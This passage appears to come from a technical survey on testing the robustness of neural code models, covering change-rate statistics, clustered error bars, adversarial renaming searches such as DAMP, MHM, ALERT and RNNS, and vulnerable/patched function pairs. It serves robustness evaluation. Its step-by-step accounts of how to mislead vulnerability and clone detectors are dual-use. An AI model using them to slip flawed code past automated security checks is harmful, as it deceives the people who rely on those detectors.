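Confidence also helps explain why answers change. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest. Suppose label a wins, with a lead of z_a − z_b over label b, and rewriting the program shifts the scores by a vector δ. Label b can overtake label a only if δ_b − δ_a is at least as large as the lead. Since δ_b − δ_a is at most √2 times the length of δ, only a large shift can overturn a large lead.

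*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) uses this inequality to explain a negative result from 201 evaluations of image classifiers. On ordinary images, checking whether the label stayed the same under six mild changes was a worse way to spot errors than using the classifier's own confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. The check did add information on noisy images and on images altered by an attacker, where the confidence was misleading. The numbers may not carry over from images to code, but the inequality holds for any classifier that picks the highest score. A prediction change rate therefore partly reflects how many predictions had close top scores. Reporting the rate separately for confident predictions would help to isolate the more worrying failures.

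For method names, the usual softer rule splits each name into sub-tokens and ignores their case and order. If tp is the number of predicted sub-tokens that occur in the correct name, fp the number that don't, and fn the number of correct sub-tokens that the model missed, then

precision = tp / (tp + fp)
recall = tp / (tp + fn)
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the correct name is `computeResult`, Rabin and colleagues count the prediction `result_compute` as an exact match. The prediction `compute` has 100% precision and 50% recall, for an F1 of 67%. `compute_model_result` has 67% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 80%.

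However, overlap is a poor guide to meaning. It can count names with opposite meanings as near matches (`notEqual` scores 67% against `equal`), as can a threshold on the distance between name vectors. Overlap also gives no credit for synonyms, so `length` scores zero against `size`.

Measures of text similarity have the same weakness. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share, and CodeBLEU adapts it to code. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) tested models that write patches for bugs. After a tool renamed the local variables, the models' scores for producing a working patch within ten attempts fell by between 50.5% and 57.31%. *HEJ-Robust* warns that CodeBLEU may show no detectable drop in such cases, because a patch can closely resemble a correct one and still not work. It recommends running the patches instead.

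If the output has a formal meaning, a tester can compare meanings directly. Aditi wrote a scorer that takes the condition in each assertion and tries every combination of true and false, for up to 16 variables or comparisons. It therefore accepts `b && a` in place of `a && b`. It also translates the new names back to the old ones first, since an assertion about a renamed design should contain the new names. The relation here is no longer that the output stays the same. It has to change along with the input:

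f(T(p)) = T(f(p))

### Several versions of one program

A rewriting tool can turn 100 programs into 1,000 in seconds, but the 1,000 results are not independent observations. The ten versions of each program share most of their code, and the tester compares them all with the same original prediction. Many of the rewrites are likely to change that prediction if the analyzer scored it only slightly above the next option, while perhaps none will if the margin was large.

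Suppose a tester makes ten versions of each of 100 programs, and 16% of the 1,000 predictions change. If the observations are independent, the standard error is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000), or 1.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is 13.7% to 18.3%. If the predictions for all ten versions of a program always change together or not at all, there are only 100 independent observations. The standard error is then 3.7 points and the interval is 8.8% to 23.2%. In that case, making a hundred versions of each program instead of ten would not narrow the interval.

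Most real data lies between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error that adjusts to how closely related items agree:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of items, s̄ the average score, and s_{i,c} the score of item i in group c. Here each original program would be a group, and s would be 1 if the prediction changed and 0 if it didn't. When items in a group tend to have similar scores, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a corrected error 3.05 times the ordinary one.

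Aditi made the same correction by a different method, drawing whole programs at random 10,000 times and recomputing the rates for each draw. The intervals are wide because the 295 assertions came from only 40 programs. After renaming, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite failed on 19.5% of the assertions it had previously got right, with an interval from 8.8% to 30.6%. The interval for its gain in accuracy was −2.5 to +21.6 points. The experiment therefore shows that renaming made the model fail on some assertions it had got right, but not whether renaming raised its accuracy overall.

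Comparing predictions on each function before and after a rewrite also usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing the two average accuracies. Miller shows this for two models answering the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model on two versions of a function. In the worked example, with one rewrite per function, treating the accuracies of 70% and 66% as coming from unrelated samples gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the drop and an interval from −0.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero. Using the individual differences reduces the standard error to 1.3 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. Readers given only the two accuracies cannot calculate this second interval, which they would need to see that the drop is real.

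Asgari and colleagues found that papers rarely reported confidence intervals or tested for statistical significance. A small sample can make a percentage unreliable even when the items are unrelated. One rewrite in *HEJ-Robust* could be applied to only seven programs, so a single changed result moved the rate by more than 12 percentage points. The paper left that rewrite out of its main claims.

### The large studies of method naming

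The best-known change rates come from two studies of method naming by overlapping teams. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* used seven kinds of rewrite to produce 4,075,949 changed programs. It tested code2vec and its successor, code2seq. Code2seq builds the vector for each path from the nodes along it and generates a name one sub-token at a time. One of the seven rewrites wrapped code in a `try` block that catches every exception. This doesn't affect normal runs, but it changes what happens after an error, so the rewritten program is not equivalent to the original under the definition in the previous section.

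Rabin and colleagues dropped that rewrite from their larger study and added GGNN, the graph network. They used three collections of Java projects from GitHub. Java-Small has about 700,000 methods and nine training projects, Java-Med about 4 million methods and 800 training projects, and Java-Large about 16 million methods and 9,000 training projects. They trained each of the three networks on each collection, which gave them nine models. They applied each of six rewrites at one place at a time, so changing the loops in a method with three loops produced three changed methods. In total, they produced 2.8 million changed methods.

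The prediction changed in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, the collection and the rewrite. The table gives the averages over the three collections, weighted by the number of changed methods.

| Rewrite | Changed methods | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a variable | 1,810,896 | 44.85% | 48.46% | 33.39% |
| Swapping true and false | 22,466 | 49.21% | 48.98% | 32.50% |
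| Exchanging a loop | 78,358 | 52.25% | 44.01% | 33.22% |
| Turning `switch` into `if` | 15,263 | 38.42% | 32.78% | 44.82% |
| Swapping two statements | 128,853 | 65.35% | 43.27% | 29.02% |
| Adding an unused statement | 766,974 | 33.82% | 39.20% | 38.51% |

When one place was rewritten at a time, swapping two independent statements produced both the highest and the lowest change rates. It changed 72.80% of code2vec's predictions on Java-Small and 26.32% of GGNN's on Java-Large. According to Rabin and colleagues, code2vec is sensitive probably because it looks up each path as a whole, whereas code2seq reads the nodes of a path in both directions and is less affected by a change of order. GGNN did worst on the two rewrites that add nodes to the tree. Rabin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant nodes can displace useful information, because the network has only a fixed number of rounds to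 pass it along. They didn't test either explanation.

The rates also depend on which programs are averaged. The two studies report identical accuracy scores for code2vec on Java-Large and identical results for renaming, so they evidently used the same trained model. But the larger study included only about a sixth as many statement swaps, and its change rate for swapping was 64.38%, compared with 56.87% in the other study.

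#### Mostly wrong to begin with

None of the nine models performed well. On the original test methods, F1 ranged from 25% to 38% for code2vec, from 42% to 59% for code2seq and from 49% to 55% for GGNN. Methods with a wrong prediction also tended to have more places where a rewrite could be applied. Among the changed methods, those with a wrong initial prediction therefore outnumbered those with a correct one by at least 4.2 to 1.

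Rewriting a program changes wrong predictions much more easily than correct ones. The contrast is sharpest for GGNN, where rewriting changed 1.9% to 8.6% of the correct predictions and 31% to 62% of the wrong ones, depending on the collection and the rewrite. For code2vec the ranges were 10% to 43% of the correct predictions and 38% to 76% of the wrong ones, and for code2seq they were 9% to 36% and 47% to 63%. On average, code2vec lost 23% of its correct predictions, code2seq 20% and GGNN less than 5%. GGNN's overall change rate was only somewhat lower than the others', but its correct predictions changed less than a quarter as often as theirs.

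When most predictions are wrong to begin with, accuracy can rise after rewriting even if a larger share of correct predictions turn wrong than of wrong ones turn right. After renaming on Java-Large, 5.0% of GGNN's correct names became wrong and only 1.3% of its wrong names became correct. But only 15.34% of its names had been correct before, so the gains outnumbered the losses and accuracy rose to 15.70%. The difference in shares therefore doesn't support Rabin and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting is likely to lower overall performance.

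They also compare F1 on the changed methods with F1 on the whole original test set, and find it lower on average in every case. For code2vec on Java-Large it was 28.72% against 37.65%. But the two sets contain different mixes of methods, because a method with ten variables enters the changed set ten times for renaming alone. After turning `switch` into `if`, code2vec's F1 on Java-Large was 62.60%, far above its score on the original test set. This was because methods with a `switch` were easier for the model, which had named 54% of them exactly right before the change, and not because the rewrite helped. A fair comparison would use the same methods before and after, and weight each method the same both times.

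#### One place or all places

Rabin and colleagues also applied a rewrite at every suitable place in a method at once. This changed more of code2vec's and code2seq's predictions than rewriting one place did, except in one comparison based on only 13 methods. The true difference may be larger, because these two models changed their predictions more often on longer methods, and a long method counts many times when the tester rewrites one place at a time but only once when all are rewritten together. GGNN's rate of changed predictions differed little between the two approaches, and in several cases it was lower with every place rewritten.

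To test whether more rewriting changes more predictions, the researchers took methods with at least four places where a rewrite could apply and rewrote a random 25%, 50% or 75% of those places. On Java-Large, renaming more variables raised the share of code2vec's predictions that changed from 45.62% to 53.32% to 56.98%, while GGNN's share stayed between 33% and 36%. Rewriting 25% of the loops changed 79.77% of code2vec's predictions, and rewriting more made no difference. But only 2,899 methods qualified for the loop test, compared with 114,748 for renaming.

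#### More training data

When trained on more projects, code2vec and code2seq changed their predictions less often in most cases. For renaming, code2vec's change rate fell from 54.92% on Java-Small to 46.55% on Java-Med and 42.06% on Java-Large. Higher accuracy could explain part of this drop, since wrong predictions change more often and a more accurate model makes fewer of them. But the share of code2vec's correct names that became wrong after renaming also fell, from 34% to 27% to 17%, so accuracy doesn't explain all of it. GGNN showed no such trend. Its change rate for renaming was lowest on Java-Small (28.17%) and highest on Java-Med (35.96%).

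However, each collection has its own test projects, so the models that Rabin and colleagues compared differ in both training and test data. Java-Small has only one test project, whose 44,426 methods reflect the habits of one group of programmers, so no statistical correction can show how the results would vary across projects. Rabin and colleagues could have separated the effects of training and test data by training all the models on samples of different sizes and testing them on the same methods.

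### Why these rates cannot be compared with accuracy drops

Vulnerability detectors are not necessarily hundreds of times steadier than code2vec, even though code2vec's change rate is 26% to 73% and researchers often report accuracy drops of only a few points for yes/no detectors. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), for example, one fine-tuned detector's performance fell by an average of only 0.1%.

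Renaming one variable changed 42% of code2vec's predictions on Java-Large but lowered its accuracy by less than two points, from 18.65% to 16.80%. Of all predictions, 3.25% went from correct to wrong and 1.40% went from wrong to correct. Almost nine in ten of the changes were from one wrong name to another, which raises the change rate without affecting accuracy. A yes/no detector cannot make such changes because it has only one possible wrong answer for each input.

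The number of possible answers also affects how often two unrelated predictions agree. Two names drawn from a vocabulary of many thousands will almost never match, so if 45% of predicted names change after a rewrite, chance explains almost none of the agreement in the other 55%. A yes/no detector that guessed with even odds would change about 50% of its answers, close to the 49% that Hort and colleagues measured. The rate for guessing is lower if the detector rarely answers "vulnerable". If it flagged a random 10% of functions on each run, only 18% of its answers would differ between runs.

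The share of correct predictions lost is the closest to a common measure, because it excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. By that measure, code2vec loses 23% on average and the yes/no detector in the worked example loses 14.3%. That gap is much narrower than the one between 42% and a drop of four points. A yes/no detector still has an advantage, because one that guessed at random after every rewrite would keep half of its correct answers by chance.

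## Searching for the rewrite that changes the prediction

A tester can use the model's output on one version of a program to choose the next version, and repeat this until the prediction changes. In their large studies of method naming, Rabin and colleagues instead chose rewrites without looking at how these affected the model's output.

Testing randomly chosen rewrites estimates the share of a program's allowed rewrites that change the prediction, averaged over many programs. Searching for the worst case measures the share of programs that have at least one such rewrite. The two measures can rank models in opposite order. Suppose that for every program, one allowed rewrite in a thousand changes model A's prediction. For one program in ten, half of the allowed rewrites change model B's prediction, and for the rest, none do. The average change rate is 0.1% for A and 5% for B, but a perfect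 search would succeed on every program for A and on only 10% of programs for B.

### Too many versions to try

The seven-line C function `count_above` from the section on rewriting has five local names: `a`, `len`, `k`, `n` and `i`. With 30 possible new names for each, renaming one variable at a time gives 150 versions. If the tester may rename several at once, each variable has 31 options, including its old name, which gives 31⁵ or about 28.6 million versions (slightly fewer, because two variables can't share a name). Testing them all at a hundred model runs per second would take more than three days. In general, k places with m alternatives each give (m + 1)ᵏ versions, and every optional rewrite, such as exchanging a loop, doubles the total.

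Rewriting one place at a time covers every place and keeps the number of programs to test small, but it misses rewrites that change the prediction only in combination. For renaming, the result also depends on which new names the tester tries. Even so, methods that use no feedback from the model are the most common kind in the review by Asgari and colleagues.

Random sampling can try combinations of rewrites. If each independent draw has probability q of changing the prediction, the chance that at least one of n draws does so is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding a change. Random sampling also gives an upper bound on q when it finds nothing, which the guided searches below do not. After n draws without a change, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below roughly 3/n, or 0.3% for a thousand draws.

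### Searching with gradients

When developers train a network, they calculate how a small change in each weight would affect its error, then adjust the weights to reduce that error. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, kept the weights fixed and calculated how changing a variable's name would affect the error. They call the method DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs).

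A name normally enters the network as a row number in a lookup table, and a small change to a row number has no meaning. DAMP therefore represents the name as a vector v with one entry for every name in the vocabulary: 1 for the current name and 0 for all others. To push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, it computes

v′ = v − η ∇ᵥJ(θ, c, y_bad)

Here c is the program, θ stands for the fixed weights, y_bad is the chosen wrong answer, J is the model's loss when y_bad is treated as the correct answer, and η is the step size. The new name is the one with the largest entry in v′.

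Take this Java method, which the model correctly names `countAbove`:

```
int f(int[] a, int k) {
    int n = 0;
    for (int x : a)
        if (x > k) n++;
    return n;
}
```

Suppose the tester wants the model to predict `indexOf` and may rename only `n`, and the vocabulary has five names. The gradient values below are made up, and η is 1.

| | `n` | `count` | `total` | `pos` | `idx` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
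| v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gradient | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| v′ | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The largest entry belongs to `idx`, so DAMP renames `n` to `idx` throughout. According to the gradient, this should change the loss by −2.1 − 0.3 = −2.4. If `indexOf` had a probability of 2% before, its loss was −ln 0.02 = 3.91, and the estimated new loss is 1.51, or a probability of 22%. This is a straight-line estimate of a curved function, so the real probability may be quite different, and DAMP has to run the model again to find it. If the model still predicts `countAbove`, DAMP can try the runner-up, `pos`, or calculate a new gradient starting from `idx`.

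The step size determines whether any new name gets a higher value than the old one, but it doesn't affect the order of the new names. With η = 0.1, `n` would still have the highest value, 0.97. To push the model towards any wrong answer, DAMP uses the loss for the correct answer and adds the gradient instead of subtracting it.

A single gradient calculation scores the whole vocabulary, so DAMP needs very few model runs. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues tried the two best names at each of two steps, or at most 2 + 4 = 6 new names for a variable. Among Java-Large methods that code2vec had named correctly, renaming one variable made the prediction wrong for 94%, and adding an unused variable with a well-chosen name did so for 78%.

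When Yefet and colleagues drew new names at random, with as many tries as DAMP had, they succeeded on 65.9% of the methods. In the average-case study by Rabin and colleagues, renaming a variable in the same collection made only 17% of code2vec's correct predictions wrong. If each try had an independent 17% chance of success, six tries would succeed on 67% of methods. The close match is partly luck, since methods differ in how easily a new name changes the prediction and the two teams drew their new names differently. But it suggests that much of the gap between 17% and DAMP's 94% comes from having several tries, and the rest from the gradient.

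Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder. Over ten target names, DAMP's success ranged from 17% for `clear` to 90% for `mergeFrom`. For four of the ten, it worked better to count variable names in the training data and choose the one that occurs most exclusively in methods with the target label. This doesn't require running the model, and its success is good evidence that code2vec ties certain labels to certain variable names.

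Yefet and colleagues also tested two graph networks on variable misuse. They renamed a variable that was neither the correct answer nor the wrong one they were targeting. DAMP made the prediction wrong in 42% of cases for GGNN and 16% for GNN-FiLM, a related network, compared with about 4% for random changes to the characters of the name. Yefet and colleagues suggest that these networks are stable because they choose among only two to five variables and have far fewer weights than code2vec, but they did not test either explanation.

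DAMP needs the gradients of the tested model or of a similar one. It also assumes that the model looks up names whole or character by character. CodeBERT instead splits names into pieces of varying length. For this reason, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) say in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* that DAMP doesn't apply to CodeBERT.

### Searching with confidence scores

A tester who reaches a model over the internet usually can't get gradients, but may see a probability for each answer. Three searches use these probabilities as a guide, and all three change only the names in a program.

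MHM, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*. In each round, it picks one of the program's identifiers at random, picks a random new name, and runs the model on the result. If p is the probability of the correct answer before the change and p′ the probability after it, MHM keeps the change with probability

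min(1, (1 − p′)/(1 − p))

Suppose p is 0.90. A change that lowers it to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always keeps it. A change that raises it to 0.95 gives 0.5, so MHM keeps it half the time. Accepting some bad moves lets the search leave a dead end. But MHM rejects bad moves less often as the model becomes less sure. For example, it keeps a change that raises p from 0.60 to 0.65 seven times out of eight. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) sets out the general form of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which also corrects for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. MHM draws names uniformly and leaves this correction out.

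Zhang, Li and colleagues tested models that classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming exercises they solve. MHM changed the prediction for 71.3% of the programs that an LSTM, a network that processes tokens in order, had classified correctly. For ASTNN, which processes syntax trees, the figure was 92.1%, even though ASTNN was more accurate on the original programs (98.2% against 92.9%). A search designed for English text changed the LSTM's prediction for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of its results were valid code.

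MHM can choose strange names, such as when it replaced `buffer` with `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in one C function. Yang and colleagues designed their search, ALERT, to choose names that a programmer might use, and for the same function it chose `queue`. ALERT hides the pieces of a variable's name and uses CodeBERT or the related model GraphCodeBERT to predict replacements from the surrounding code. For each occurrence of the name, it generates 60 candidates and keeps the 30 whose vectors are closest to the original name's vector.

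It then ranks the variables by importance. For each occurrence of a variable, it replaces the name with an "unknown" token and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The variable's score is the sum of these drops. A greedy search starts with the highest-scoring variable, tries every new name for it, keeps the one that lowers the probability most, and moves on to the next variable until the prediction changes or no variables remain.

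The greedy search can get stuck, because the best name for one variable may be a poor choice once others have changed. ALERT then switches to a genetic search, which keeps a set of candidate renamings. For three variables a, b and c, it begins with three candidates, each renaming a different variable to the best name from the greedy search. It makes new candidates by joining the first part of one to the second part of another, so a candidate that renames only a and one that renames only c can produce one that renames both. Sometimes it swaps in a random name instead. After each round, it keeps the candidates that lower the probability most. For a function with five variables, Yang and colleagues' settings allow 25 rounds of 64 candidates, or 1,600 model runs.

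ALERT changed 53.62% of the correct predictions made by CodeBERT, fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities in Devign, and 76.95% of those made by GraphCodeBERT. The greedy search alone changed 49.42% and 71.98%. Across three tasks, adding the genetic search raised the success rate by an average of about five points on CodeBERT and seven on GraphCodeBERT, but nearly tripled the number of model runs.

Four programmers rated the new names in 100 short C functions on a scale of 1 to 5 for how natural they looked and how well they preserved the original meaning. ALERT averaged close to 4. MHM averaged 1.86 in the paper's results, though the paper's introduction gives 2.18. When MHM used only names from ALERT's list, its ratings rose almost to ALERT's level, so the difference comes from the list of names rather than the search.

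Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, went back to a large list of names, but took them from real code. Their method, RNNS, uses a separate network to turn each name into a vector, so that it can look for new names near those that have already lowered the model's confidence. If e is the vector of the best name so far and e₀ that of the previous best, RNNS updates a running average of its moves and searches around a point further along:

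d ← 0.8 d + 0.2 (e − e₀)
seed = e + d

For example, suppose the vectors have two dimensions, d starts at zero, and the best name moves from (1, 1) to (3, 2). Then d becomes (0.4, 0.2), and RNNS searches near (3.4, 2.2). It takes the 60 names closest to that point, leaving out any that differ too much from the original name in length or meaning, and runs the model on each. It does this up to six times per variable. Choosing the 60 names requires no model runs, so the list they are chosen from can be very long.

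Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran all three searches on 18 models. The table gives the attack success rate for six of them, with the average number of model runs per program in brackets. Author detectors predict who wrote a program, and CodeT5 is another pretrained model.

| Task and model | MHM | ALERT | RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 50.51% (862) | 52.29% (1,080) | 69.18% (588) |
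| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 75.19% (540) | 74.29% (622) | 81.63% (405) |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeT5 | 86.51% (344) | 76.66% (721) | 89.45% (344) |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 39.66% (972) | 28.67% (2,155) | 46.50% (666) |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 9.58% (491) | 10.40% (1,467) | 41.28% (1,122) |
| Authors, CodeBERT | 64.70% (775) | 34.98% (683) | 73.39% (1,030) |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 models. It changed the length of names less than MHM did, and it renamed fewer variables, about 3.6 on average compared with 5 to 6 for the other two searches. Zhang, Ma and colleagues didn't ask people to rate its names.

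The high rates for vulnerability detection reflect the detectors as much as the searches. The three detectors were right on only 64% to 67% of the test functions, while always answering "non-vulnerable" would score about 54%. Many of their correct answers were probably close calls or luck, which a search can easily overturn. The clone detectors, which were right at least 97% of the time on a balanced test set, were harder to mislead.

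### Searching with answers alone

If a model returns only an answer, a search on a single program can't measure whether a rewrite is closer to changing that answer. Random sampling still works, and so can a genetic search that scores each candidate on many programs at once, because it can try to increase the number of wrong answers. *Searching for Quality* (Applis, Panichella and Marang, 2023) used a genetic search whose candidates are sequences of rewrites instead of lists of names. According to Asgari and colleagues, the search tries to lower the model's F1 score as far as possible. A tester can calculate F1 without probabilities because it depends only on the predicted and correct answers. Using sequences also lets the search combine different kinds of rewrite, whereas MHM, ALERT and RNNS can only rename.

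This kind of access has become more important. The success rates above are for models from 2021 or earlier, many of which have since been replaced by general language models. Researchers still use the older searches to generate test programs. *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) used MHM on vulnerability detectors, along with dead code that stores a fragment of another program in an unused string. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) describes both DAMP and MHM as ways to generate altered samples. A success rate measured on CodeBERT is weak evidence about a 2026 model, so testers have to measure the rate again on the newer model.

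A search guided by the probability of an answer needs many more runs when the model is a language model that answers in text. A tester can estimate the probability by asking the same question many times, but reducing the standard error to five percentage points can take 100 repetitions. A search that would otherwise need 600 model runs would then need 60,000.

The variation between runs also creates false successes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, however the program is written. A search that tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, and it will report that version as a failure. The tester therefore has to run both the original and the reported version many more times and compare how often each gets a wrong answer.

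### What a success or a failure proves

A successful search proves that at least one of the allowed rewrites makes the model wrong, provided that the rewritten program is equivalent and has the same correct answer. It doesn't show that the failure is common in practice. Programmers are unlikely to call a variable `scsqbhj`, a name that DAMP found for one of the graph networks. ALERT's names are more plausible, but a name picked from 150 plausible ones because it misleads the model is still an unusual choice. To estimate how often users will see a wrong answer, a tester needs a random sample of the changes that programmers make, rather than changes selected to make the model fail.

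Searching also makes faults in the rewriting tool more dangerous. If one rewrite in a thousand accidentally changes what the program does, such faults barely affect an average over random rewrites. But a search may try hundreds of versions of each program, and it stops at the first that changes the prediction, which could be a faulty one. Testers should check with particular care that the reported rewrites are equivalent, which is practical because there are few of them.

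An unsuccessful search proves much less than a successful one. On the GraphCodeBERT clone detector, MHM and ALERT each succeeded on only about 10% of programs, which could have been mistaken for good robustness. RNNS then succeeded on 41%, with fewer model runs than ALERT. If all three searches used the same programs, RNNS found a working rewrite for at least a third of those on which ALERT had failed. Some of the names RNNS used may have been missing from ALERT's list, in which case ALERT could not have found them however long it ran.

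The success rate also depends on which rewrites the search allows. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed their limits on length and similarity, RNNS's success rate on the CodeBERT author detector rose from 73% to 92%, and the average number of runs fell from 1,030 to 448. A low success rate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which rewrites the search allowed and how many it tried.

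Trying every allowed rewrite shows for certain whether any of them changes the prediction. This is easy for the 150 single renamings of `count_above`, but ruling out all 28.6 million combinations would take a mathematical proof about the network. Yefet and colleagues knew of no method that gives such guarantees for discrete inputs like code.

### Comparing searches fairly

A fair comparison between searches gives each one the same number of tries, since extra tries can only help. Yefet and colleagues gave their baselines as many tries as DAMP. Yang and colleagues stopped MHM after 100 rounds, while ALERT's limit grew with the number of variables.

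They also gave MHM the same natural names as ALERT, which isolates the effect of the search but removes MHM's wider choice. With the same names, ALERT beat MHM on all six models and used about half as many runs. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues let MHM use its own vocabulary, it beat ALERT on 10 of 18 models, and ALERT used more runs on 12. ALERT performed much the same in both papers, within three points on each of the six combinations of task and model they share, so the ranking changed because MHM had different names to choose from.

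RNNS clearly beat MHM on 11 of the 18 models, where it succeeded more often with fewer runs on average. On the other seven, it used more runs. For the GraphCodeBERT clone detector, for instance, it averaged 1,122 runs and MHM 491. Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that the high success rates don't come from extra runs, because the models that took the most runs were not those with the highest success rates. But a search stops as soon as it succeeds, so one would expect it to take longer on models that are hard to mislead, whether or not extra runs help. This pattern doesn't show how MHM would have done with another 600 runs. A better comparison would report each method's success rate after 100, 500 and 1,000 runs, with the same rewrites allowed for both. Asgari and colleagues likewise want shared benchmarks on which researchers report the number of queries and the running time.

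### Reusing the failures on other programs and models

If a rewrite also works on other programs or models, the search does not have to be repeated for each one. Yefet and colleagues found that most of DAMP's rewrites worked only on the program for which it had found them. One exception was the unused line `int introsorter = 0;`, which made code2vec predict `sort` with a probability of 100% when added to several unrelated methods. They also found no significant evidence that rewrites found for one graph network would mislead another trained on the same data.

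A permanent test set built from failures found by searching against one model will make almost any other model look more robust, because the searched model fails every case by construction. A new search against the other model might find just as many failures. To compare two models, the tester has to search each of them separately, with the same rewrites and the same number of tries. The stored cases can still show whether a known failure has returned after an update.

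## Edits that should change the answer

A detector that labels every function "clean" will pass any test that only looks for changed predictions. To catch it, a tester needs edits that reverse the correct answer.

### A one-line patch

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, define such edits by their effect on the correct answer. Let g(p) be 1 if program p contains a vulnerability and 0 if it doesn't. The label-preserving edits of the earlier sections satisfy g(T(p)) = g(p), whereas an edit T is label-inverting if g(T(p)) ≠ g(p). A detector f that is right about p should therefore change its answer after a label-inverting edit:

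f(T(p)) = 1 − f(p)

This C function greets whoever types a name:

```
void greet(void) {
    char line[64], name[16];
    if (!fgets(line, sizeof(line), stdin)) return;
    strcpy(name, line);
    printf("Hello, %s", name);
}
```

`fgets` reads up to 63 characters, and `strcpy` copies them into an array with room for 16, without checking the length. A long line overwrites whatever lies next to the array in memory, which is a buffer overflow. One new line before the copy fixes it:

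```
    if (strlen(line) >= sizeof(name)) return;
```

Changing `>=` to `>` in the patch brings the bug back. A line of exactly 16 characters then passes the check, and `strcpy` writes 17 bytes, including the terminating zero. Deleting one character can therefore flip the correct label, even though renaming every variable or replacing a loop with an equivalent one does not change it.

Label-inverting edits are harder to produce than rewrites. A tool can rename variables in many functions without analyzing what they do, but removing a bug requires knowing where it is. Researchers therefore take most of these edits from version histories, where a programmer has already found and fixed the bug.

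If a detector gives the same answer for the unpatched and patched versions of a function, one of the answers must be wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. If the answers differ, the tester needs to know which version is patched, because the detector may have labeled them the wrong way round.

### Scoring a function together with its patch

A yes/no detector has four possible outcomes on each pair of versions. The pairwise evaluation in PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset of C and C++ functions, reports all four.

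| Answer for the vulnerable version | Answer for the patched version | Correct answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable | clean | 2 | a |
| vulnerable | vulnerable | 1 | b |
| clean | clean | 1 | c |
| clean | vulnerable | 0 | d |

Ordinary accuracy counts the two versions separately, so it equals (2a + b + c)/2. The four shares add up to 1, which means that b + c = 1 − a − d, and therefore

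accuracy = 0.5 + (a − d)/2

A detector that always gives the same answer before and after the patch has a = d = 0 and scores exactly 0.5, whichever answer it gives for each pair. A detector scores below 0.5 only if it gets more pairs backwards than right.

The same difference, a − d, is also the detector's recall minus its false alarm rate. Recall is the share of vulnerable versions it flags, a + b, and the false alarm rate is the share of patched versions it flags, d + b.

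Detectors that behave differently can have the same accuracy. One that flags every program scores 0.5, and so does one that gets both answers right in 45% of pairs and both wrong in another 45%. The first never changes its answer after a patch, while the second changes it in 90% of pairs but is wrong as often as it is right. Reporting only a, the share of pairs with both answers right, has a different weakness, because tossing a coin for each version would get a quarter of the pairs right.

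### Six detectors and 13,100 patches

Risse and Böhme built their test, VulnPatchPairs, from Devign, a dataset of functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU. Devign's vulnerable functions come from just before a commit that fixed a vulnerability, and its other functions come from just before commits that did something else. The dataset did not include the patched versions, but it did include the commit identifiers, so Risse and Böhme could fetch the patched versions themselves. VulnPatchPairs has 26,200 C functions. Half are vulnerable functions from Devign, and the other half are the same functions after the fix.

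They fine-tuned two versions of each of six pretrained models, one on Devign's usual training set, where the clean functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones, and the other on pairs. They tested both versions on Devign's usual test set and on pairs. The table gives the accuracies, and its third column gives a − d, calculated from the second.

| Model | Usual training, usual test | Usual training, pairs | a − d on pairs | Pair training, pairs | Pair training, usual test |
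|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 0.693 | 0.414 | −0.172 | 0.616 | 0.546 |
| CoTexT | 0.673 | 0.503 | 0.006 | 0.607 | 0.575 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.655 | 0.342 | −0.316 | 0.596 | 0.546 |
| CodeBERT | 0.651 | 0.294 | −0.412 | 0.571 | 0.548 |
| VulBERTa | 0.639 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| PLBART | 0.633 | 0.524 | 0.048 | 0.598 | 0.572 |
| Mean | 0.657 | 0.434 | −0.132 | 0.598 | 0.559 |

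After standard training, the models' mean accuracy fell from 0.657 on the standard test set to 0.434 on pairs. When Risse and Böhme applied eleven label-preserving edits to the standard test set, the same models lost only 2.5 percentage points on average. A tester who had tried only these edits would have thought the models fairly reliable.

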